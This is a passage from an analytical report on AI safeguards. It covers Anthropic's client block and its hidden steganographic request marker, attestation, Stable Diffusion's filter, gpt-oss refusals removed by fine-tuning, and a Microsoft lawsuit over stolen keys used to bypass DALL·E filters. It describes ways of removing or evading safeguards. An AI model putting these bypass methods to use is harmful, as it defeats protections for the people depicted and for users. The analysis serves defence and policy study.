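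The critics also objected to lock-in. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". George Hotz, another well-known programmer, predicted that Anthropic would drive people to other model providers instead of back to Claude Code. But a developer known as banteg thought a polite error message was the gentlest response Anthropic could have chosen, since it could have closed accounts or billed users.

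Some users work better with another tool. AI Central describes a test in which OpenCode and Claude Code did the same programming job with Opus 4.6. OpenCode finished in 7 minutes with no mistakes in its code. Claude Code took 14 minutes and made two design errors, apparently because it lacked the live error reports that OpenCode gave the model. One job is too few to rank the two programs, and in a different test OpenCode produced text more slowly. Still, the harness can affect the result enough to matter to a programmer.

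The block did little to keep Claude's safety restrictions in place. A subscriber who switched to an API key, as Anthropic wanted, paid more but could keep using OpenCode without Claude Code's safety instructions. Claude's trained refusals and Anthropic's classifiers applied with either a subscription or a key, as they did with the stripped fork.

### OpenAI's open client

OpenAI took the opposite approach to subscriptions. In January, Raad said that OpenAI would work with OpenCode so that Codex subscribers could use their plans there. AI Central reports that OpenAI then authorised ChatGPT Plus and Pro credentials in OpenCode and extended the permission to OpenHands, RooCode and Pi.

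OpenAI publishes the source code of its command-line client, so anyone can read how the client identifies itself, including any secret stored in the code, and build a program that identifies itself the same way. OpenAI therefore has to rely mainly on checks that work for any client, such as account limits and server-side classifiers. If it allows other harnesses, it also gives up some control over the instructions and permission prompts its subscribers get.

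OpenAI may have had a commercial motive as well as a generous one. It was competing with Anthropic for programmers, many of whom had just lost access to their preferred tool. OpenCode gained 18,000 stars on GitHub in the two weeks after the block, and OpenAI's offer gave OpenCode's users a reason to try a different model.

A company can also publish its client's source code and still restrict which clients its subscribers use. Google's Gemini CLI is open source, but in February Google restricted the accounts of subscribers who had used their Gemini plan through OpenClaw, according to the *Crackdown* post. Like Anthropic's block, the restrictions came without warning.

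### Four kinds of evidence

A provider that wants to accept only its own client can ask for evidence of four kinds, each harder to imitate than the last.

The weakest check relies on the name the client sends. A web browser sends each site its name and version, and a coding agent can do the same. OpenCode and similar tools had their requests accepted for months by sending Claude Code's name. The name is useful for counting versions or tracing a fault, but whoever runs a program can make it send any name.

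The server can also check the form of the request. Claude Code sends its own standing instructions and list of tools in a certain order. An imitator has to match all of this and keep up with every new version, but the official client produces these details on the user's machine, where the imitator can study them. A strict check also risks rejecting legitimate users, because the instructions and tools they add make their requests look unusual too.

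Checking the form of a request does burden rival harnesses. A harness like OpenCode attracts users because it gives the model different tools and instructions. If it has to send Claude Code's to get its requests accepted, it loses much of what makes it different.

Stronger evidence comes from a secret inside the program. The program uses the secret to calculate a value for each request, and the server checks whether the value is right. alex000kim (2026), a programmer who read Claude Code's exposed source, found such a mechanism. The client left a fixed-length blank in each request, and a compiled part of the program, beneath the readable code, filled it with a calculated value just before the request was sent. He compared this to the copy protection on films and music.

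Just as a disc player has to contain whatever it needs to decode a film, the client has to contain whatever it needs to calculate the value. The client's maker can hide the secret in compiled code and change it with each release, which makes imitation slower and more tedious. But the client runs on the imitator's own computer, so he has everything he needs to work out the calculation or reuse it.

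The mechanism depended on a feature flag, and alex000kim couldn't tell whether Anthropic's server rejected requests without a valid value or only recorded them. A comment in the code suggested that the server might not enforce the check strictly. He thought the mechanism would not stop a determined rival for long, though it helped explain why OpenCode had needed increasingly awkward workarounds.

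Hardware-backed attestation avoids keeping the secret in the program. Many computers and phones contain a security chip that holds a private key and never releases it. As the machine starts, the chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads. A server can send a random number, which the chip signs together with the fingerprints. The server checks the signature using information from the chip's manufacturer. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old answer, and the server can detect altered software because its fingerprint is different.

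Attestation works with a coding agent only if there is an unbroken chain of trust from the chip to the client. On an ordinary computer, the chip typically attests to the software that starts the machine and the core of the operating system. The operating system then has to attest to the client. If the owner can change the operating system in ways the chip doesn't record, the operating system's attestation provides little assurance about the client. Attestation is therefore easier on a phone or games console, whose maker decides what may run, than on a programmer's laptop.

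### What attestation leaves unknown, and what it costs

Even with perfect attestation, Anthropic would learn only which program sent a request. A thief, a reseller's customer, or someone collecting Claude's answers to train another model can use an unmodified copy of Claude Code. Another program can also operate the official client, as Zed does with permission, and the fingerprint would be the same.

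Attestation wouldn't make the contents of a request true either. A genuine client sends the model whatever false statements a project's files contain.

Client attestation could preserve some client-held safeguards. If a provider accepted only attested clients, a user who deleted the client's security instructions couldn't expect to get answers through the same account. But this would restrain abusers only if the provider also stopped selling direct access to developers or required every developer's program to pass inspection. Anthropic does neither, and direct access is a large part of what it sells.

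The arrangement makes more sense for company laptops. An employer already decides what runs on them, and it could let only an approved, unmodified client connect to its gateway. This would fix much of the weakness in managed settings, which a replaced client can ignore. Employees would lose some freedom over machines that their employer owns.

Attestation would cause more problems for users on their own computers. It could shut out anyone with an older machine, an unusual version of Linux or a rented server without a suitable chip. Makers of small open-source harnesses would need the provider to approve each release. A user who modified her own copy to fix a fault, or to turn off telemetry that the settings don't control, would lose access. Some designs also give the provider a lasting identifier for the machine, though others use temporary keys to avoid this.

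Attestation blocks modified clients, which researchers often need. The experiments described earlier compared the same model in different harnesses, or switched safeguards on and off. If the provider accepted only attested clients, researchers would need its permission for each variation. They could still read the official program, but a copy altered to show what it sends might no longer work.

Attestation also gives the user no assurance about the official client. In June 2026, a developer examined an authentic copy of Claude Code, digitally signed by Anthropic, and found that it was secretly marking some requests.

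### The marker in the date

Claude Code sends the model the date in a sentence beginning "Today's date is". From version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026, the client sometimes changed the punctuation of this sentence. It could use one of several nearly identical apostrophes, and it could write the date with slashes instead of hyphens. Hiding information in something that looks ordinary is called steganography.

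The client first checked whether the user had set it to send requests to an address other than Anthropic's. If so, it looked at the computer's time zone and compared that address with two hidden lists. One contained the domains of Chinese companies and of services that resold or relayed access to Claude. The other contained names associated with Chinese AI laboratories, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

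The developer, who publishes as Thereallo, described the code in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026). Four forms of apostrophe showed whether the address matched the first list, the second, both or neither. Two forms of date showed whether the time zone was Chinese. Together they gave eight combinations, enough to sort users into groups but not to carry the contents of a file.

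The marker missed many people in China and could flag people who had done nothing wrong. Someone who reached Anthropic's own address through a VPN, which disguises a user's location, would have sent the unmarked sentence. An engineer in Shanghai whose foreign employer ran its own gateway would have sent a marked one. Thereallo's machine didn't meet the conditions, so he found the marker by reading the program rather than by noticing a strange apostrophe.

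Putting the marker in the prompt probably helped it reach Anthropic. A reseller relays its customers' requests to Anthropic and can discard telemetry, but it has to pass on the prompt for the model to do the work. Most customers would have been running an ordinary copy of Claude Code, without knowing that the date identified the service they had paid.

The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits the discovery to the Reddit user LegitMichel777, who described the secret transmission as "a fundamental violation of user trust". The release notes for version 2.1.91 didn't mention it. Anthropic had also encoded the lists so that a simple search of the program's text wouldn't find them.

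Shihipar replied on 30 June that the marker was "an experiment we launched in March", meant to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs. He said Anthropic had since introduced stronger protections, which he didn't describe, and had been meaning to remove the marker for a while. Anthropic removed it on 1 July, according to Exame's *China alerta para risco de segurança no Claude Code, da Anthropic* (2026).

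Anthropic had reasons to suspect resellers and Chinese laboratories. It doesn't offer Claude in China, citing national security, but many engineers there use it through overseas proxies, often paid for by their employers (Huang, *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code*). In February the company had accused three Chinese firms of using Claude on a massive scale to train rival models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). It later told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest known attack of this kind, which Alibaba denied.

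### The Chinese warning

Alibaba told its employees to stop using Claude Code from 10 July and to switch to Qoder, its own coding agent. On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs, warned that Claude Code contained a "security backdoor". According to Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool*, the database warned that the client might send users' regions and identity identifiers to remote servers without their consent. It advised users to remove or upgrade versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 and to monitor outgoing traffic from their development tools.

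Anthropic answered that people in China had never had permission to use Claude Code, as Chow (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*. This was consistent with its policy but didn't address the complaint about secrecy, since a user without permission can still object to a program that hides what it reports about her. The code also ran on permitted users' machines, even if it marked few of their requests.

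The code Thereallo published is not a backdoor in the usual sense of a hidden way into a system, because it doesn't let Anthropic run commands on a laptop or fetch files from it. Penligent, a security company, suggests the narrower term "covert channel" for code that classified the user's environment, and treats the affair as a failure of transparency. The database was right that the client passed on information about users without telling them. Its reference to identity is harder to assess from the marker alone, which revealed a time zone and a category of address. In Thereallo's excerpt, the client can also include the user's email address in the same part of the prompt, but as plain text.

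The two governments' policies and the two companies' commercial interests affected how people described the marker. Alibaba had a competing product to promote and an accusation to answer. But the advice to upgrade would also have appeared in an ordinary security notice, and anyone could check the finding against an old copy of the program.

### Decoy tools

Another of Anthropic's measures against distillation had been revealed in March, when Claude Code's source became public. In some sessions, Claude Code could signal Anthropic's server to add fake tools to the tool list in the prompt. If a rival recorded the traffic to train its own model, that model might learn to call the fake tools. Trend Micro also found this function in the exposed code.

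The server created the decoys, but the client had to request them, so someone who controlled the client could stop requesting them. A feature flag also limited which sessions used the function. alex000kim estimated that anyone serious about copying Claude would need about an hour with the source to work out how to bypass it. He concluded that Anthropic's real protection was probably legal.

A second measure in the same code relied less on the client. The server would withhold the text the model wrote between tool calls and send a summary with a cryptographic signature instead. When the client returned the summary, the server could use the signature to recover the original text for the model. Someone recording the traffic would get only the summary, and editing the client wouldn't reveal the full text because the server never sent it. At the time of the exposure, Anthropic had enabled this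 only for its own staff.

A user who wants to know why the agent deleted a file may learn less from a summary than from the original text. But Anthropic can at least tell her that she is reading a summary, and the protection works even if she knows about it.

### The price of a hidden signal

The marker could catch only people who didn't know about it. A reseller who knew could easily avoid it, which is why Thereallo argued that it would mainly catch "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". He thought Anthropic should have used a documented telemetry field and mentioned it in the release notes.

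Following that advice would have limited Anthropic to catching careless resellers, since the others would have read about the signal in the release notes. The hidden marker could also catch competent resellers who hadn't yet examined the new version, and it could do so for 89 days, from 2 April until Shihipar's reply on 30 June. Anthropic hasn't published how many resellers it identified in that time or how many legitimate users it marked, so nobody outside the company can say whether the experiment was worthwhile.

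Anthropic could expect someone to find the marker eventually. Claude Code runs on programmers' own computers, where they can inspect it, and some of them were already looking for hidden functions after the exposure in March. A test on Anthropic's servers, which customers cannot inspect, might have stayed secret for years.

The discovery damaged trust as well as the marker's usefulness. Thereallo didn't consider the code malicious, but he wrote that hiding a signal in the prompt "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". Malwarebytes, a security company, made a similar point: people who accept the risk of giving a tool access to their files and commands may expect some telemetry, but not a hidden channel that classifies where their traffic goes.

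That loss of trust can weaken the safeguards that protect users. A programmer relies on Claude Code to show her accurately what the agent is about to do and to keep it inside the sandbox she chose. If she stops trusting the official client, she may switch to a harness with no sandbox, or to a fork whose maker promises that it doesn't spy on her. She would have no more assurance about that fork than she had about Claude Code, and possibly much less.

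## Safety filters shipped with downloadable models

In August 2022, the British company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions, for anyone to download and run. The package included a filter meant to black out sexual images. Like the safeguards in a coding client, the filter ran on the user's machine. The model ran there too, so someone who removed the filter could generate images without going through a provider, whereas someone who removes the safeguards in Claude Code's client still has to send requests to Anthropic.

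### The filter beside Stable Diffusion

Stability AI didn't document how the filter worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, reconstructed it from the public code.

The model first generated an image. CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with captions, then turned the image into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP gives similar embeddings to pictures and phrases with similar meanings, so the filter could compare the image's embedding with 17 stored ones, each representing a banned concept.

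The comparison used cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions of two embeddings agree. For an image *a* and a concept *b*, it is (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), and it approaches 1 as the directions converge. Each concept had its own threshold, and the filter blacked out any image whose score exceeded at least one of them. Three more embeddings represented children, and if an image came close to any of these, the filter lowered all 17 thresholds. For example, an image that scored 0.19 against a concept with a threshold of 0.20 would normally pass, but the filter would block it if a likeness to a child had lowered the threshold to 0.18.

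The image therefore existed before the filter examined it, and the program on the user's machine controlled whether it was shown. On Hugging Face, a site that distributes the model, the filter has its own folder and weights, and the image model works without them.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the model's safety filter as "included by default", with settings that users could readily adjust, and says it is meant to remove images the user might not want. The filter could protect users who didn't want to see explicit pictures, but it did little for a person whose likeness someone else wanted to put into one.

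The filter also had large gaps. Rando and colleagues identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 were sexual, so the filter ignored violence and gore. It blocked harmless pictures too, such as Boykis's (2022) image of dolphins. When Rando and colleagues asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, but it blocked none when they substituted Joe Biden or Penelope Cruz. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) used other classifiers in its experiments, citing the filter's high false positive rate. Errors like these gave people with innocent purposes a reason to turn the filter off.

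The developers had published the concepts only as embeddings. According to the model card, as reproduced by the hosting company DeepInfra, this was to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The developers told Rando and colleagues they wanted to spare users the explicit words. Either way, the secrecy mostly affected application developers, who couldn't tell from the documentation that they needed a separate check for violence.

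Those developers had the most use for the filter. If a company ran Stable Diffusion on its own servers and sold access through a website, the filter became a server-side safeguard that customers couldn't change or remove, although the company still could.

### Removing images before training

Rando and colleagues thought that removing sensitive images from the training data would probably prevent misuse far better than any output filter. Stability AI tried this in version 2.0, released in November 2022, three months after the first version (Meyer, 2022).

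The company removed sexual images from the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said the aim was to prevent child abuse imagery. He argued that an open model could include images of children or sexual images but not both, because a model that has learned to draw both can combine them. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that some users called this censorship and a group named Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions.

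Mostaque answered that users could put sexual content back through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. He also said that adding material to a model was much easier than removing it. His reply may have reassured the artists who objected, but it also described how an abuser could undo the protection. Still, fine-tuning takes images, computing time and some skill, so the protection in version 2.0 was harder to undo than the first version's filter.

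Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also checked the technical reports of image and video models often used for deepfakes. Only the reports for FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned selecting training data for safety, each in one to three sentences.

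### Language models without a provider

The same problem arises with open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If the user runs the model herself, no company checks her account, screens her requests or keeps a server log. She also controls the weights, which encode the model's trained refusals.

In August 2025 OpenAI released two such models under the name gpt-oss. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller has 21 billion and can run on a machine with 16 GB of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that developers will sometimes need extra safeguards "to replicate the system-level protections" of OpenAI's own service. OpenAI usually calls such a document a system card, but it chose "model card" this time because other people would be building the systems that use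 the models.

OpenAI deliberately didn't train the models to keep their written reasoning within its content rules, because such training can teach a model to hide what it is doing. The reasoning can therefore include material that the final answer would leave out, so OpenAI advises developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users.

Developers using gpt-oss also can't rely on a system prompt as much as OpenAI can with its hosted models. In one test, the system message prohibited the model from saying a certain phrase unless a secret condition was met, and the user message was an attempt to get the model to say it anyway. The larger gpt-oss model said the phrase 22% of the time, compared with 8% for o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar ability. The two models did about equally well against known jailbreaks. Developers can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist weaknesses they find,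 but other people can also fine-tune it to remove its refusals.

### OpenAI's test of a hostile version

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI altered gpt-oss before its release, as an attacker might. The researchers imagined an attacker with expert knowledge, strong training software and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

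The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with practice in searching the web, and another on computer security exercises.

On a biology test that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored about zero because it always refused, while the altered version scored above the human experts' baseline of roughly 20%. The altered version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

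OpenAI compared the results with o3, a hosted model it had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the two performed about equally on average. The security version scored below o3 on every test and solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

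The decision to release the model therefore depended on what it was unable to do. OpenAI had trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but the test assumed that an attacker would remove those refusals, and OpenAI's staff had just shown that this was possible.

Wallace and colleagues say a real attacker might do better than they did, because their training sets were small, their harness was simple, and they didn't try putting back the documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked most urgent.

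OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to the danger because other downloadable models already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. But Wallace and colleagues point out that if every developer compares its model only with the last release, a series of small steps could eventually put a highly dangerous model in public hands.

### Guard models and licences

Several developers offer a separate safety classifier, often called a guard model, alongside their open-weight models. Casper and colleagues name Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. A guard model does much the same job as the classifiers a provider runs on its own servers.

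As with the Stable Diffusion filter, a company can prevent its customers from removing a guard model, but someone who runs the main model herself can leave the guard out. Casper and colleagues consider it valuable to release such tools, but "trivial" for anyone with the model to disable them.

Licences work differently because they impose duties on people who already have the files. Stability AI required anyone who passed on Stable Diffusion to include its licence, which made the recipient responsible for using the model legally and ethically. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* says the licence on its most capable models prohibits unlawful or exploitative use. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, with a separate usage policy.

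A licence can influence a company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect. It has little force against an anonymous user, because the developer must first discover the misuse and then show which model was involved. Hidden identifying marks could help identify the model, but Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model can make current marks undetectable.

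### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge still has that knowledge, so an attacker only needs to remove the refusal. If the model never learned the dangerous material, the attacker has to teach the material to the model.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without certain biology texts. A program searched each document for terms associated with biological threats, and more than 90% of documents had too few of these terms to need further checking. The strictest version of the filter discarded all the rest, while in a milder version a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

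The filtered models performed much worse than the unfiltered one on the removed subjects and about as well on everything else. The researchers then fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. (Each step adjusts the weights once, using a batch of examples.) The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly weakened the other methods' protection, had no effect on the filtered models.

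O'Brien and colleagues state several limitations of their study. Their models were small and not built to compete with others of their size. The tests measured harmless knowledge related to biological threats, mostly through multiple-choice questions, rather than the ability to make anything. A filtered model could also answer well when given a text that contained the answer. This matters for agents because anyone who runs their own harness can attach a search tool. The researchers reply that a person with the same search tool could read the text themselves, so the model might add little.

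The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, whereas Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with millions of dollars. Nobody has shown that filtering would withstand that attacker.

OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It had removed some hazardous material from the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to do worse in biology than o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, but the two performed similarly. This filtering was much milder than removing nearly everything that mentions a subject, and the two models may have differed in other ways. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering depends on how a developer does it, and add that developers rarely publish enough detail for anyone to compare methods.

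Casper and colleagues report that filtering works best when developers remove a whole area of science or engineering. It has not made models durably less toxic, and it is hard to apply to computer security because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. For example, a coding model that had never read about software vulnerabilities would be of little use for fixing them.

### Training that resists alteration

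Developers can also train a finished model to make later tampering harder. In one method, circuit breaking, they train the model so that harmful material produces internal signals unrelated to the original ones, while harmless material produces the same signals as before. The model then has trouble using what it knows about the harmful subject.

The developers of such methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best protection lasts only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers attack the models. Ordinary safety training typically fails within dozens of steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

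Even thousands of steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that size could take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though collecting suitable training text may be harder.

Researchers test their methods in different ways, which is part of the difficulty. *TamperBench* (2026) says the field has a crisis of "reproducible and realistic evaluation". It offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences.

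Combining filtering with circuit breaking helps in some cases. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking stopped a filtered model from using dangerous text in its prompt, which filtering alone could not do. But no combination of defences worked when they fine-tuned the model before supplying the text.

Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025. They found reports of selecting training data for safety for six of the families. They found tests of a deliberately altered version only for gpt-oss, and no reports of training to resist tampering. Developers may have done such work without documenting it, and the review doesn't cover models released after October 2025.

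### What remains in each case

The stripped fork of Claude Code and an altered copy of gpt-oss are both modified software with restrictions missing, but their users are in very different positions.

| Safeguard | Modified client, hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Client instructions, permission prompts | The user can remove them | The user can remove them |
| Account checks, server classifiers, server logs | Still in force | None, unless the user sets them up |
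| Trained refusals | Still in force, though input can sometimes get around them | Present at first, removable by further training |
| Gaps in knowledge from filtered data | Still in force, though the client can supply text | Present at first, harder to remove than refusals |
| Later repairs | Reach every user at once | Reach only users who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal of the model | Ends access through the provider | Doesn't affect existing copies |

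The second column applies only if the client keeps sending requests to the same provider. If the user connects the client to a model on her own machine, the third column applies. If a company hosts the open-weight model for her, that company can run its own server layers.

The last two rows matter most when a fault appears after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which, according to Casper and colleagues, had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Deleting the official copy would make a model harder to find, as Anthropic's takedown notices did with the leaked client, but anyone who already had a copy of gpt-oss could keep running it without OpenAI.

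A developer can't recall released weights, so testing beforehand matters more. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model to a small group first and then more widely, so that the developer can find problems while it still controls access. Stability AI did something like this in 2022, but it gave researchers the model only 12 days before the public release and added the filter only three days before it.

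### The case for open release

Supporters of open release value some of the same properties that make these models hard to control. Researchers can study a downloaded model in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow. Casper and colleagues cite independent safety research on DeepSeek R1, a near-frontier Chinese model, as an example. Stability AI says open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood". Rando and colleagues examined Stability AI's filter this way and found that it ignored violence. That gap could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the filter had run only on a company's private servers.

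Users also gain privacy. OpenAI suggests that open models may be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost can rule out a hosted service. Roy needed his long denylist because his agent sent its conversation off his machine, which it wouldn't have to do with a local model.

Another benefit is independence from the developer. Anthropic could cut off subscribers' use of OpenCode overnight because every request passed through its servers. Nobody can do that to a model stored on the user's own disk. Casper and colleagues also list innovation and a wider distribution of power as benefits. They think that some models could enable serious misuse if released openly, and that others could concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed.

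Casper and colleagues discuss a few technical compromises, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's servers while users run the rest, or tying the model to approved hardware. Splitting the model would mean that every request passes through the provider again, but it would slow the model down, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing part. They treat these arrangements as possible steps towards an open release but don't count them as open-weight releases, because users can't run the whole model independently.

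## Clients built for misuse: the Azure OpenAI lawsuit and the 2025 espionage campaign

Someone who wants to misuse a hosted model can write their own client instead of altering the official one. Microsoft has described a group that used its own software and stolen credentials to sell access to an image generator. Anthropic has described another that ran Claude Code inside its own larger program to break into companies and government agencies.

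### Stolen keys for an image generator

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud platform. In late July 2024 it discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group responsible produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

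An Azure key is a random string of 52 letters and digits, so the group is very unlikely to have guessed one. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group collected keys that customers had exposed in public. Programmers sometimes leave a key in code they publish, and thieves run programs that search for these keys. Microsoft was more cautious in its complaint, saying it did not know how the group had obtained all the keys but alleging a pattern of systematic theft from several customers.

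The group's client software gave users a simple page for typing prompts and choosing settings, and its relay server passed their requests to Azure with stolen credentials and returned the images. Microsoft says this let people use the stolen keys without writing any code. Someone who emailed Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one relay had more than 3,500 users, but several of the people who wrote to them seem to have been members of the group trying to blame each other.

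This client had no reason to include safeguards, so preventing misuse depended on OpenAI's and Microsoft's. OpenAI had removed the most explicit images from DALL·E's training data. Microsoft's classifiers checked prompts and results for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rated each at one of four severity levels. By default, Azure also rewrote prompts for DALL·E to reduce certain risks, such as depictions of public figures.

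According to the complaint, the client had features meant to prevent this rewriting and to tell users when Azure had rejected a prompt. Microsoft says these features helped the group work out how to get past its filters. A provider can't easily withhold such feedback, because honest developers also need to know why a request failed. Microsoft doesn't say how many requests its filters stopped, so their failure rate can't be calculated from the thousands of images.

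Azure also attached a record to each image identifying the service that made it. The group's system could replace this record with its own. Microsoft could decide on its servers whether to make an image, but it could not control the record in a file it had already sent.

The filters mainly protected the people users wanted to depict in images, while the key check protected Microsoft and its paying customers. Three of the alleged users, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, accessed the service without permission but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules. They may simply have wanted to use it without paying.

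### The lawsuit and its outcome

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* lists claims under four federal statutes covering computer fraud, circumvention of technical protections, trademarks and racketeering. Microsoft added two claims under Virginia law, for interfering with its property and its contracts. The court kept the complaint sealed until mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use of Its Generative AI Services*.

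Many of the suspects lived abroad, so Microsoft emphasised the parts of their network that were in Virginia. The group used one .org address and one .net address, and the organisations that manage those domains are based there. The relay also saved images to an Amazon server in the state. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on.

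In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and called the wider network Storm-2139. It divided the members into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. It had also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

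When the court papers became public, members of the network speculated about who the unnamed defendants were. Some published the names and personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence that legal action deters such groups. The suit clearly alarmed them, but that doesn't show they stopped. According to the complaint, two of the defendants had relays that also worked with several other companies' AI services, and a third had one for Google's cloud.

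Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases with entries up to June 2026, records the seizure of the group's domains but no arrest or judgment. It reports arrests in one other case and prison sentences in another, so Microsoft would probably have included similar results here.

### Whether anti-circumvention law covers AI safeguards

Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) points out that protections against misuse work only when technology and the law can enforce them. One law Microsoft relied on was section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure meets this test if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply some information or process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work.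 The encryption on a film is a standard example. Section 1201 is separate from the ban on copying that Anthropic used against forks of Claude Code.

Microsoft makes two arguments under section 1201. The first is that the software behind Azure's AI service is a copyrighted work and a customer's key is the information needed to access it, so using a stolen key circumvents an access control. The second is that the group got past the content filters and so reached parts of the software that Azure would otherwise have blocked.

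The first argument follows the wording of the statute closely, but American courts have disagreed about whether using someone else's password, which works much like a stolen API key, counts as circumvention. In 2004 a federal court in New York held that a company that did this had avoided getting permission but had not circumvented the password protection itself. In 2010 a federal court in California took the opposite view.

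The second argument is harder to make. A content filter determines whether a customer gets an image, and until the service makes the image, there is no image to control access to. Microsoft answers that the protected work is its own software. But a customer whose harmless prompt passes the filter uses much the same software, so it's unclear what else the group gained access to by bypassing the filter. If a court accepted this argument, someone who used their own paid account and worded a prompt to get past a filter might also be violating copyright law.

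The judge didn't need to settle either question to grant the preliminary injunction. Microsoft had to show, among other things, that it was likely to succeed on a claim that justified the order, and a claim of unauthorised access to its computers could have been enough.

Section 1201 seems a poor fit for most safeguards held in client code. Someone who deletes the security instructions from her copy of Claude Code still signs in with her own account and reaches the same model, because the instructions influenced the model's answers but didn't control access to it. A server that rejects any request without a value calculated by the official client comes closer to controlling access. The law might therefore do more to help a provider keep out rival clients than to stop people from removing safety instructions.

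It could also affect red-teaming, in which researchers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. The US Copyright Office reviews proposed exemptions from section 1201 every three years, and in 2024 it considered one for red-teaming. An existing exemption covered good-faith research into security flaws, but supporters of the new one worried that the existing one might not cover tests for bias or other harmful outputs.

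The Office recommended against the exemption. It recognised the value of the research but concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. For example, an exemption wouldn't have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account. The decision did not make red-teaming illegal, but researchers still have no explicit protection if a company makes the kind of argument Microsoft did.

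### An espionage campaign that used Claude Code

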